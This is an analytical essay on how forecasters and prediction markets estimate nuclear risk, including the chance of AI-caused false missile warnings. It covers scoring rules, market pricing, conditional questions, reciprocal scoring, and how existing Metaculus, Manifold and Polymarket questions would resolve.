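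The log score is more sensitive near zero. The expected cost of the same error is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.001 × ln(0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.007

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Saying 40% when the truth is 30% costs about three times as much under the log score and about 120 times as much under the Brier score. For rare events the log score is clearly better, but 0.007 is still a tiny difference to find among the ups and downs of a forecaster's record.

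Quiet years also say little about which forecaster is right. Each year without an event is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as likely if the true chance is 0.1% as it is if the true chance is 1%. The evidence favours 0.1% by 20 to 1 after n independent years, where

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 330

The 81 years without a nuclear attack since the bombing of Nagasaki favour a 0.1% annual chance of attack over a 1% chance by only about 2 to 1. Asking a separate question about each of the nine nuclear-armed states would give 330 question-years in about 37 years, but the questions wouldn't be independent, because a nuclear confrontation involves at least two states. A single attack would favour the 1% chance by 10 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 250 years without one.

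Mistakes by the judge make this worse. If the judge wrongly resolves the question Yes in more than about 0.45% of the years when nothing happened, the question resolves Yes more than 0.55% of the time. That is closer to 1% than to 0.1%, so the forecaster who said 1% gets a better expected Brier score than the one who correctly said 0.1%.

Prizes can distort forecasts more than scores do. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about unrelated events, each with a true chance of 1%, and gives one prize for the best score. Someone who answers 0% to every question beats an honest forecaster whenever none of the events happens, which is 82% of the time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues more generally that forecasters have a reason to be honest only if their reward is proportional to a proper score.

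MacKay also describes a score for exceptional events such as earthquakes. Forecasters lose a share of their usual pay equal to the probability they report. If the event happens, they also lose their pay multiplied by the natural logarithm of one over that probability. On pay of $1,000 a year, a forecast of 1% costs $10 and a forecast of 0.1% costs $1. If the event happens, the further losses are about $4,600 and $6,900. This is a sensible way to discourage false alarms, but it doesn't separate the two forecasters any faster than the log score does. Under either score, a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% loses on average about $7 a year more than one who says 0.1%. The penalty may also be impossible to collect after a nuclear war.

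### Why market prices overstate small risks

A prediction market seems to avoid the scoring problem, because traders who think a price is wrong can bet against it. But a bet on a distant event ties up money. Suppose the true risk of a nuclear detonation in the next four years is 1%, and traders want to earn 4% a year. A No share pays one dollar at the end if there is no detonation, so it is worth

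0.99 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.85

A Yes share and a No share together pay one dollar, so a No price of 85 cents means a Yes price of 15 cents, and newspapers would report a 15% risk. If the platform pays 4% interest on the money in the share, the No share is worth 99 cents and the distortion disappears.

These traders would buy No only if Yes cost more than 15 cents, and Yes only if it cost less than about one cent. Between those prices they have no reason to trade, so the price depends on people who are frightened, bored or betting on a hunch, and it won't always climb to 15%. A reader who sees 6% on such a market can't tell whether anyone believes that is the real probability.

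A nuclear war might leave the platform unable to pay people who bought Yes, which lowers what they will pay for a share. If a buyer thinks there is only a 25% chance that the platform could still pay after a war, then a 1% chance of war makes a share that pays $1 worth a quarter of a cent. A false alarm wouldn't stop the platform from paying, so prices on false alarms and on nuclear war are wrong by different amounts. Dividing one by the other would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often an alarm leads to war.

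### The market that Polymarket removed

Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that bettors placed $425.4 million on geopolitical questions at Polymarket in the week ending March 1, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, up from $163.9 million the week before. Two days later, Polymarket removed its market on when a nuclear weapon would next detonate, which offered deadlines of March 31, June 30 and the end of the year. The Block found at least $650,000 of trading in a cached copy of the page, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* puts the total close to $1 million.

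Polymarket also deleted a post on X that gave a 22% chance of a detonation during 2026. Discounting would explain only about three percentage points of that figure, assuming ten months to go, a true risk of 1% and traders who wanted a 4% return. Some of the rest may have reflected expected nuclear tests, which Polymarket's published rules for a 2026 detonation counted along with attacks, and some was probably alarm in the first week of a war. It is hard to find out more because Polymarket archived the market instead of closing it, and 404 Media says that no record of it remains on the site.

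Critics who worried about insiders could point to a few newly created accounts that, The Block reports, had just made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they happened. The head of Kalshi, a rival exchange, said that "regulated prediction markets are not allowed to do war markets". Kalshi had its own dispute over a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. When he died, the exchange settled the bets at the last traded price, under a clause meant to stop people from profiting from a death. Traders who expect such a clause to apply are partly forecasting a price rather than the event.

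A market price could also influence the crisis it is supposed to forecast. Walberg (2026), in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market*, imagines an anonymous trader who buys millions of dollars' worth of contracts on an Israeli strike and pushes the price from 25% to 60%. News outlets report that markets expect war, and Iranian intelligence officers have to decide whether the trader has inside knowledge or is a government trying to frighten them. Scholars of crises usually argue that a threat is believable when it is expensive, like moving an aircraft carrier. A $3 million bet is far cheaper and easy to deny, but it can look like a leak. It can also make it hard for the government that placed it to back down, because doing so looks weak once everyone expects a strike.

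Walberg describes what a state could do but gives no example of a state that has done it. In nuclear warning, though, even a small effect could be dangerous. NORAD counted analysts' expectations as evidence of an attack, alongside satellites and radar. If a jump in a detonation market's price convinced analysts that an attack was likely, one faulty sensor might then be enough to cause a false alarm. It seems unwise to run a public, real-money market on nuclear use for the sake of a price that is hard to interpret anyway. A survey panel can publish its forecasts weeks later, and a stranger can't move them with a large bet.

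### Near-term questions that carry information

One remedy is to ask about more common events that will resolve sooner, then use the answers to update the forecast of the rare event. These proxy questions are easy to think of, but it is harder to tell whether they improve the forecast.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find good forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and other existential risks and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI would be to cause extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

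The researchers used those answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, still had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

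Eight people is a very small sample, and the method took more than 20 interviews. A question's value of information also depends on the forecasters' theories, so a group that shares a mistaken theory will rate an irrelevant question highly. The organisers can test for this by recording the conditional forecasts in advance and checking, once the proxy question resolves, whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this when their first questions resolve in 2030.

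The same calculation works for nuclear questions. A simple version uses the Brier score. If C is the proxy event and U is the event that matters, the value of asking about C is

P(C) × (P(U|C) − P(U))² + P(not C) × (P(U|not C) − P(U))²

This is the average improvement in the Brier score for U from learning whether C happened. The maximum for any question is P(U) × (1 − P(U)). In 2024 Williams and colleagues asked nuclear experts how various events before 2030 would change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 (median 5%). The table applies the formula to the experts' median answers.

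| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and a NATO country other than the US | 10% | 15% | 2.3% |
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 20% | 0.5% |
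| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation | 1.3% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | 5% | 0% |

A deliberate detonation would change the experts' forecast more than any other event in the table, but a question about an invasion of Taiwan is about six times as useful because the invasion is much more likely. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different groups of experts. The accidental detonation scores zero only because the experts' answers cancel out. About half or more of all survey participants would have raised their forecast after such an accident, while about 15% would have lowered it because the accident might frighten governments into acting.

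We can't learn much about AI from any of these events. A better proxy for AI's role might be an official statement that a nuclear-armed state uses machine learning to classify possible missile launches. Promises of human control are a worse proxy. The invented forecaster who starts at 5% and moves to 4% or 6%, depending on whether a state signs such a promise, gets about 0.2% of the maximum value from the answer.

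Proxies can also help show which forecasters to trust, though only to a limited extent. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes, including some on nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. These results are a reason to give less weight to the public's nuclear forecasts, but they don't help in choosing between the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1%.

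Telling individual forecasters apart by accuracy takes many questions. If the true chance is 30% each time, it takes about 16 questions on average for the results to favour a 30% forecast over a 60% forecast by 20 to 1, and about 140 to favour it over a 40% forecast by the same margin. A tournament can ask that many questions about the near future in a few years, but collecting 330 independent question-years about nuclear war would take generations.

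### Conditional questions

A conditional question about a rare event lets a forecaster estimate a probability that isn't tiny. Forecasters can more easily judge how often AI would be to blame for a serious false alarm than directly estimate the chance of AI causing one in the next three years.

Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021) is a clever example. It asked whether, if a nuclear attack killed someone, the site's own forecast of such an attack would have risen above 20% on any day in the week before. The 87 forecasters gave this a 50% chance. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so Metaculus annulled the question on January 1, 2024, without scoring any forecasts.

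Metaculus also offers pairs of questions, one for each outcome of the condition. In *Fatality due to Nuclear Detonation by 2025?*, 25 forecasters gave a 2% chance of a death if China and Taiwan were in armed conflict by 2024, and 1% if they weren't. There was no conflict, so Metaculus annulled the 2% forecast, which was the more interesting one, and resolved the 1% forecast as No. If each condition has a 5% chance of being met, a tournament needs 20 questions like the annulled one to expect to score one. Conditional questions are therefore better for showing how forecasters reason than for finding out who is right.

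They are also easy to answer inconsistently. An overall forecast has to be an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of the condition:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

If someone gives nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance overall, they can't give it 4% if China invades Taiwan and 4.5% if it doesn't, because the overall chance must lie between the other two. Williams and colleagues dropped forecasts that broke this rule or contradicted the person's written reasons. Of their 151 respondents, 50 had at least one forecast dropped, though the dropped forecasts were fewer than 5% of the total. Most of these people had worked on the surveys for hours, so more effort alone won't fix the problem. A survey form could check the arithmetic and show people any conflict before they submit their answers. For example, someone who says 5% overall, a 25% chance of invasion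 and 11.5% if China invades must say about 2.8% if it doesn't.

Two conditional forecasts can be consistent with each other and still mislead readers about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who believes that mandates save lives could still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate than in one without. Similarly, nuclear war could be more likely in worlds where states rush AI into their warning systems simply because states rush when they are frightened.

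Karger and colleagues recommend asking forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues asked about policies such as a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command, they told participants to count only the policy's own effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the states. Nobody can check how well participants did this. For events such as an invasion of Taiwan, Williams and colleagues asked for ordinary conditional forecasts, which don't isolate the effects of the event.

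### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasters still need an incentive to be accurate when a question won't resolve for decades. Reciprocal scoring provides one by dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for how accurately they predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard on the question, their best strategy is to do the same and report the answer they reach.

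In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as accurately when they are scored against a panel of superforecasters as when they are scored against real outcomes. They recruited 1,284 people online and used ten questions about things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group knew the researchers would score them against the outcomes, a second group knew they would be scored against the panel's forecasts, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median error, measured relative to the control group's average, was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored on the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group, where lower is better. On a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than people scored on the panel's forecasts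 (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weak evidence about forecasting nuclear war. All the questions were about ordinary quantities less than a month ahead, so people could look up recent figures and expect others to do the same.

Regardless of the experiment's results, the method has an advantage for rare events. Its target is a number that the organisers have as soon as the survey ends, so they can measure errors in orders of magnitude. If the other group's median is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is off by one order of magnitude, but the Brier penalty for the same gap would be only about 0.00008.

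The method's weaknesses are also different for nuclear questions. Forecasters may settle on an obvious number without doing any work, such as the 5% or 1% in published surveys. They also have a reason to ignore private information, since the other group won't have it. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 forecasters has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That argument works for facts any forecaster could find, such as those in an article in an obscure language, but not for what a former warning officer learned under a security clearance.

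Williams and colleagues tried the method in their nuclear survey by asking everyone to predict the median expert's forecasts. Superforecasters predicted the experts' median for catastrophe by 2045 better than experts did, but experts did better for nearer events. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median for catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third. But experts who were good at predicting the medians for nearer events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. Someone could therefore get a lower or higher forecast by choosing which test to judge experts by.

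Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want to apply the method to judgments about which questions are informative (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). This use may suit nuclear risk better, since experts who disagree about the danger might still agree on what evidence would change their minds.

### Asking for very small numbers

Incentives don't help much if people can't express what they believe. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers surveyed college graduates, whose median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they asked people from the same sample again in a different way, the median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million. The second version asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and it also gave examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The surveys don't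 show which change moved the answers, or whether either version measured a real belief.

Specialists probably have firmer views, but nobody has shown how much firmer. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The spread of answers in the 2024 nuclear survey suggests that experts struggle too. The middle half of their forecasts of an accidental detonation before 2030 ran from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold difference.

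*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the tournament, suggests that people could give odds of "1 in X", or first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. A survey could also show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a biological catastrophe and 0.8% to one from a natural pandemic has implied that 80% of the risk is natural, and may want to reconsider. The same kind of check would catch incoherent conditional forecasts. These suggestions are sensible, but they come without test results.

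Until someone tests these answer formats, the safest approach is to split the panel at random, ask half for percentages and half for "1 in X", and publish both medians. If both halves say roughly 0.1%, the number probably reflects a belief. If one says 1% and the other 1 in 100,000, readers should be told that the format caused most of the difference. Both halves should see the same example answers, spread evenly across the scale so they don't pull forecasts in one direction.

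### Five linked questions

The remedies work better together because each covers a gap in another. The questions below are for a panel split into two separate teams. They use the definitions of a serious warning and an AI cause from the finished false-alarm question. The numbers are one imaginary forecaster's answers.

| Question | Answer | How the organisers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: will a nuclear-armed state say officially, during 2027, that it uses machine learning to classify possible missile launches? | 30% | Log score, in early 2028 |
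| Fighting: will fighting between two nuclear-armed states kill more than 500 people in any calendar year from 2027 to 2029? | 20% | Log score, in 2030 |
| Warning: will the public learn by the end of 2031 of a serious false warning of missile attack that happened between 2027 and 2029? | 40% if there is fighting, 15% if not | Log score on the branch that happens |
| Cause: if so, will public evidence show that AI caused at least one such warning? | 10% | Log score, or annulled if there is no such warning |
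| Detonation: will a nuclear weapon explode by the end of 2029 because of a false warning that AI caused? | 1 in 10,000 | Distance from the other team's median, in orders of magnitude |

The answers have to be consistent with each other. The chance of a public warning is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 20%. Multiplying by 10% gives a 2% chance that the public learns of an AI-caused warning. If the forecaster also answered 5% to the finished false-alarm question, the survey form should show her the difference and let her decide which number to change.

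The form should also ask how the 2% would change after an official statement about machine learning. If she says 4%, then the chance without a statement must be about 1.1%, and the question has about 0.9% of the maximum value. That is modest, but the information arrives in early 2028. If the statement comes and she still says 2%, the organisers learn that the proxy matters less to her than she claimed.

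Her forecast for the detonation must also count AI-caused warnings whose cause the public never learns, since those could lead to a detonation too. If she thinks the public would learn of AI's role in a quarter of cases, her estimate for all AI-caused warnings is 8%. She might then guess that 1 in 800 of them would lead to a detonation, which puts the chance of an AI-caused detonation at 1 in 10,000. Readers who think this is much too low can say whether they disagree about how often AI causes warnings, how often its role stays secret or how often such a warning leads to a detonation.

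One near-term question can't establish anyone's skill, so the organisers should add 20 or 30 others on subjects such as missile tests, military AI contracts and UN votes. They should repeat the whole set every year with both new and returning forecasters, to see whether a forecast is stable or people are just repeating a familiar number. If fighting breaks out between nuclear-armed states, they should keep collecting forecasts but hold back the results until it ends.

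## What platforms have asked and how to read the answers

Forecasters have answered many public questions about nuclear weapons and many about harm from AI. A search for questions about both found six. Only three of those are about an event in the world, and the other three are about government promises or software inside military systems.

### Six questions that mention both

The search focused on Metaculus and Manifold, using web searches, the platforms' own listings and the related questions linked on their pages. The nuclear markets found on Polymarket were about detonations from any cause. One web search each for the RAND Forecasting Initiative and for Good Judgment Open, a public site run by a company that Tetlock co-founded, found no open question linking AI to nuclear events. The search did not cover Kalshi. Other questions may well exist, for example among the long-range ones in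 Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Horizons Project* (2021), most of which resolve by 2030, 2035 or 2050.

will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Manifold's *What will the next world-wide crisis be?* has one answer about an AI that kills someone and another about war or nuclear use. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is about countries that threaten or attack each other over AI progress. The table also includes the two Metaculus questions about promises of human control and the 2022 forecasts of neural networks in nuclear command.

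| Question (long titles shortened) | Platform and date | People | Latest probability found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold? | Metaculus, by will_aldred, July 2024 | 34 | 30% (October 2025) | Open, due January 2036 |
| What will the next worldwide crisis be? | Manifold, 2025 | 49 | 32% for an AI that kills someone unprompted, 37% for a G20 war or nuclear use (November 2025 or later) | Open until 2030 |
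| Will any country threaten or commit aggression over an AI race before 2030? | Manifold, by September 2025 | 10 | 59% (October 2025) | Open |
| Will the next US Nuclear Posture Review affirm that only humans may authorize nuclear use? | Metaculus, November 2021 | 41 | 78% | Yes, October 2022 |
| Will Russia publicly affirm the same by 2024? | Metaculus | 79 | 1% | No |
| Will the US or China build a neural network into nuclear command by 2028? | Metaculus, reported by Wehsener and colleagues, 2022 | Pro Forecasters | 20% for the US, 15% for China | Open, due January 2038 |

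The closest match on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site was *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a user's suggestion that was waiting for review in June 2025. It lists 50% for both Yes and No, but those are starting values, not forecasts. Its only description is a link to a news story. It would have closed after one month, although it was about the next ten years.

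### Two subjects that rarely meet

The popular nuclear questions are about explosions, whatever the cause. Metaculus' *Will a nuclear weapon detonation kill at least 10 people in 2024?* (2024) drew 960 forecasters and resolved No. Another 500 people gave a 25% chance of a nuclear weapon being detonated as an act of war by 2050, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *Will there be at least one fatality in the US from a* (2021). By comparison, the most popular question in the table above had 79 forecasters.

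Some nuclear questions distinguish causes by what leaders intended, but they don't mention AI. Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality due to accidental or unauthorised* (2021) had 132 forecasters and resolved No. Its page links to a question on whether the first offensive detonation by 2050, if there is one, will be inadvertent, the kind that follows a false warning. Forecasters gave that a 21.9% chance.

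Multiplying these numbers gives a rough ceiling on the risk from AI false alarms. If there is a 25% chance of a nuclear attack by 2050, and a 21.9% chance that the first one would be inadvertent, then the chance of an inadvertent first attack by 2050 is about 5.5%. The risk from AI is probably far lower, because AI probably wouldn't cause all such attacks. The 21.9% estimate is also shaky. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, dividing the median for inadvertent use by the sum of the medians for inadvertent and deliberate use gives about 57% for the experts and 17% for the superforecasters.

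Metaculus also has a popular question about who can order a launch, *Will the US President continue to have unrestricted authority to use nuclear*. On that question, 98 forecasters gave a 94% chance that the president's authority will last until 2030. The question is about the president's legal power, which could stay the same while software took over much of the work of preparing the decision.

By June 2026, 468 Metaculus forecasters had given a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will result from AI. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* and *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over* cover deaths and damage in any setting. In the comments on a Manifold market about AI killing more than 5% of humanity, a list of possible catastrophes gives "Nuclear" and "Artificial Intelligence" as separate answers, although one war could fit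 both.

A trader on Manifold's *What country will detonate the next nuclear weapon?* asked what would happen if an AI hacked an arsenal or built its own weapon. The market's creator added a "not a country" answer, which covers an AI that steals a bomb as well as groups such as ISIS. But if an AI system's false warning led North Korea to launch, the market would resolve to North Korea, and the result would not show that AI was involved.

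The list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Sempere and three co-authors in 2023 has a similar gap. None of the 24 questions in its militarization section is about nuclear weapons. They cover subjects such as the growth of military spending on AI, whether any country will build autonomous battle drones, and whether experts would give a military AI a better than 40% chance of seizing $200 million worth of weapons if it tried. The international relations section has one question, about whether the field's surviving leading scholars will think AI has made geopolitics less stable 25 years after it can do much of the world's office work.

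The question closest to a nuclear one, in the list's miscellaneous section, is whether China, Russia or the United States will have a written military plan for using AI to completely destroy one of the other two. A judge would need to see a secret war plan to resolve it.

The omission from the list mattered because Metaculus turned some of the list's questions into a public series on the future of AI. Will Aldred, the analyst who adapted them, seems to be the will_aldred who later wrote the question on deterrence, so at least one person involved noticed the missing subject.

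Forecasters take machine error seriously. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus recruited 13 Pro Forecasters to answer eight questions about nuclear risk that year. They gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and thought a mistake or false alarm was the most likely cause, though none of the eight questions was about a false alarm. They counted two dangerous incidents in 50 years, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, a rate of 4% a year.

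A direct question would have tested whether these numbers fit together. A rate of 4% a year comes to about 3% for the rest of 2022. If half of the 0.35% came from false alarms, about one such alarm in 18 would have to end in full-scale war. Some forecasters might have found that reasonable during a war in Europe, and others might have lowered their forecasts.

### Competing definitions of a detonation

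Detonation questions with similar headlines can be about different events. Manifold's *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated by end of 2023?* has broad criteria, while its *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* has narrow ones. The table compares both with Polymarket's 2026 detonation market and one of the eight Metaculus questions from 2022.

| Question | Tests | Accidents | Retaliation for a nuclear attack |
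|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, any detonation in 2026 | Count | Count | Counts |
| Manifold, any detonation by the end of 2023 | Count | Count | Counts |
| Manifold, offensive use in 2026 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Metaculus, offensive American detonation in 2022 | Excluded | Count | Counts |

The last two headlines both contain the word "offensively", but an accidental explosion would count for only one of them. Whether tests count makes an even bigger difference to the forecasts. The Pro Forecasters gave an 11% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon during 2022, tests included, and a 2% chance of a Russian detonation that killed someone outside Russia. A headline with the 11% figure would have frightened people about an attack, when most of that probability came from a possible test.

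The traders on the 2023 Manifold market also had to decide what counts as a nuclear explosion, because its creator hadn't said how to treat a blast that gets some of its energy from nuclear material and the rest from ordinary explosives. A trader suggested requiring most of the energy to come from fission or fusion, and the creator adopted that rule.

In October 2023 the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests. One trader thought it looked like a nuclear test. Konstantin Kosachyov, a senior member of Russia's upper house of parliament, wanted an international legal assessment of whether it counted as one. Traders looked up the American description, which mentioned chemical explosives and radioactive tracers but no material that could sustain a chain reaction.

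They also discussed subcritical experiments, in which explosives act on too little nuclear material for a chain reaction to keep going. The creator was 90% sure these didn't count. The market resolved No at the new year, after 301 people had traded on it.

That result seems right, but the energy rule excludes some real weapons tests. If a state secretly tests a design at such a low yield that the chemical explosives release more energy than the fission, the test doesn't count as a detonation. Many people would still call it a nuclear test, and rivals would probably accuse the state of cheating.

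Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) defined nuclear "use" broadly in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. They counted any detonation outside a state's own territory, including a test in a remote place. They admit that it is unsatisfying to group a Russian test above the Kara Sea with a strike on Kyiv, but they thought that separating tests from attacks would be worse. In their example, a state explodes a small weapon high above international waters and calls it a test, though nobody has set up any test equipment. The electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics of an adversary's warships nearby. Whether this was a test depends on the state's purpose, which outsiders can't observe.

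Oddly, though, their definition of "use" excludes an underground test on a state's own soil and an accident at one of its own missile bases, however many people the accident kills.

### How existing questions would treat an AI false alarm

Suppose a neural network in a warning centre misclassifies sunlight as incoming missiles. The officers believe the warning, the president orders what he thinks is a counterattack, and 200,000 people die. The table shows how this would probably count under seven sets of rules if it happened while each question was open.

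| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any detonation (Manifold, 2023 rules) | Yes | The cause doesn't matter |
| Offensive use (Manifold) | Probably Yes | The strike was deliberate, and there was no earlier nuclear attack for it to answer |
| $1 billion AI incident (Manifold) | Unclear | The rules exclude simple models that do one narrow job |
| 1,000 deaths blamed on AI (Manifold) | Unclear | People may blame the officers or the president |
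| AI loss of control (Manifold) | Unclear | The network did something its developers didn't intend, but a human gave the order |
| Worldwide crisis, AI answer (Manifold) | No | The network made a mistake and had no goal of its own |
| Aggression over AI (Manifold) | No | The president attacked because of the missiles he thought were coming, not because of the other country's AI |

The only questions likely to resolve Yes are the two that don't mention AI, so price changes in the AI markets give almost no information about the danger of an AI false alarm.

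The rule in the crisis market came out of a conversation with traders, one of whom asked why the AI's intentions should matter. The creator compared a death from a misunderstood instruction to manslaughter and a death from an AI's own goals to murder, and counted only murder. Under that rule, a robot that killed one person for its own reasons would count as a worldwide crisis. A nuclear war that a warning system started by mistake would instead resolve the market to the answer about G20 wars and nuclear use.

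### Prices and forecasts that don't mean what they seem to

Only one answer in the crisis market can resolve Yes, so the seven prices should add up to 100%, but they add up to 170%. The creator gives 57% to the answer that nothing will happen, which leaves 43% for all the crises together. Dividing every price by 1.7 lowers the AI answer from 32% to about 19% and the answer on war or nuclear use from 37% to about 22%. This correction is rough, because the prices may not all be too high by the same proportion.

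One trader noticed the problem and recommended buying No on everything. A No share in each of the seven answers would have cost 5.30 mana and paid 6 mana, a guaranteed profit of 13%. But the bet would tie up the mana for about four years, so the return would be only about 3% a year in play money.

The market's rules were also still changing. Only after people had bet did the creator decide that no more than one answer could resolve Yes. Anyone who had bought several answers, assuming that more than one could resolve Yes, would have had a worse deal than they thought. The description also gives two different thresholds for climate displacement and contains a leftover sentence in which a chatbot offers to search for current information.

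Prices in markets with few traders can be unreliable. On Manifold's *Will nuclear weapons cause at least [1, 1000, 100000] deaths in 2025?*, seven traders put the chance of at least one death at 8% and the chance of at least 1,000 deaths also at 8%. Both figures can be right only if there is almost no chance of between 1 and 999 deaths, but the market also counts accidents and tests, which could kill that few. The market on offensive use in 2026 fell from 5% to 2% in about three weeks that spring, while the number of traders rose from 49 to 53. One person who bought 500 mana of Yes gave the reason as "Diluting the polls to prevent nuclear war". Kendiukhov, in *AI doom markets*, lists Manifold markets on topics such as how AI might kill everyone, and warns that many of them have little money behind the price.

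A displayed forecast can be out of date. The market on aggression over AI stood at 59% in September 2025 and again on October 30, with the same ten traders and 640 mana of trading. Nobody had traded in between, so the price was already more than a month old when a visitor in late October saw it as current. Another Metaculus question, *If there's a non-test detonation of a state's nuclear weapon by 2050*, is about whether the first such detonation will be accidental or unauthorised. One copy of its forecast gives 20.9%, from 15 people, and another gives 10%. Anyone who quotes either figure should give its date.

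The 960 forecasters who answered the question about 2024 ended on 0.1%, but that was their forecast on December 31, so it is a poor guide to the risk they saw in January. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 25% chance of a nuclear attack by 2050, which works out at a little over 1% a year. Most of the tenfold gap between the two annual figures could come from the late date of the 2024 forecast rather than from inconsistency.

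In 2022 the Pro Forecasters could not enter a probability below 1% on any question except the one about a full-scale exchange. Metaculus therefore reported several medians as "≤1%", which is an upper limit and not a forecast of 1%.

Platforms are most likely to hide forecasts during a crisis, when the forecasts are most interesting, so the public record probably contains too many from quiet months. Metaculus started a nuclear forecasting tournament with Rethink Priorities in 2021, and made it private for a time after the invasion of Ukraine to review its security (Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021)). Polymarket removed its market on a nuclear detonation during the Iran war.

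The forecasts about neural networks in nuclear command also reflect the chance that the public finds out, so they aren't directly comparable to the forecasts about public promises.

The forecast on deterrence after AGI needs the most careful reading. The headline is negative, so 30% is the chance that deterrence fails. But deterrence can fail without a war, for example if one country's AI can find all of another's submarines and so remove its ability to threaten retaliation. In a companion question on the same page, 60 people gave an 8% chance that a third world war will have happened by five years after AGI. The two groups of forecasters differ, but the gap suggests that many think deterrence is more likely to weaken than to end in catastrophe.

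The resolution date is also awkward. The question is due to resolve on January 1, 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for five years to pass. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, and forecasters gave about a 25% chance that it would arrive before March 2029. If both questions define AGI in the same way, those forecasts put the chance of AGI by the start of 2031 between 25% and 50%. The date is probably a placeholder that the administrators will move. If it isn't, forecasters may be guessing how the question will resolve if AGI hasn't arrived.

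Finally, this question uses AGI only as a date, so AGI doesn't have to cause deterrence to fail. If deterrence failed in 2035 because of a new kind of missile that people designed without AI, the headline would still be true.

### The Carnegie pilot

Forecasters may disagree enormously even when the question is clear and the crowd is large. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated their chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to Kwong and colleagues, the answers ranged from 0.000000005% (1 in 20 billion) to 0.02% (1 in 5,000), a four-million-fold difference.

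Kwong and colleagues wanted to know whether such disagreement is normal and whether forecasting could help explain it. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops, one each on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists, and 36 people took part in all.

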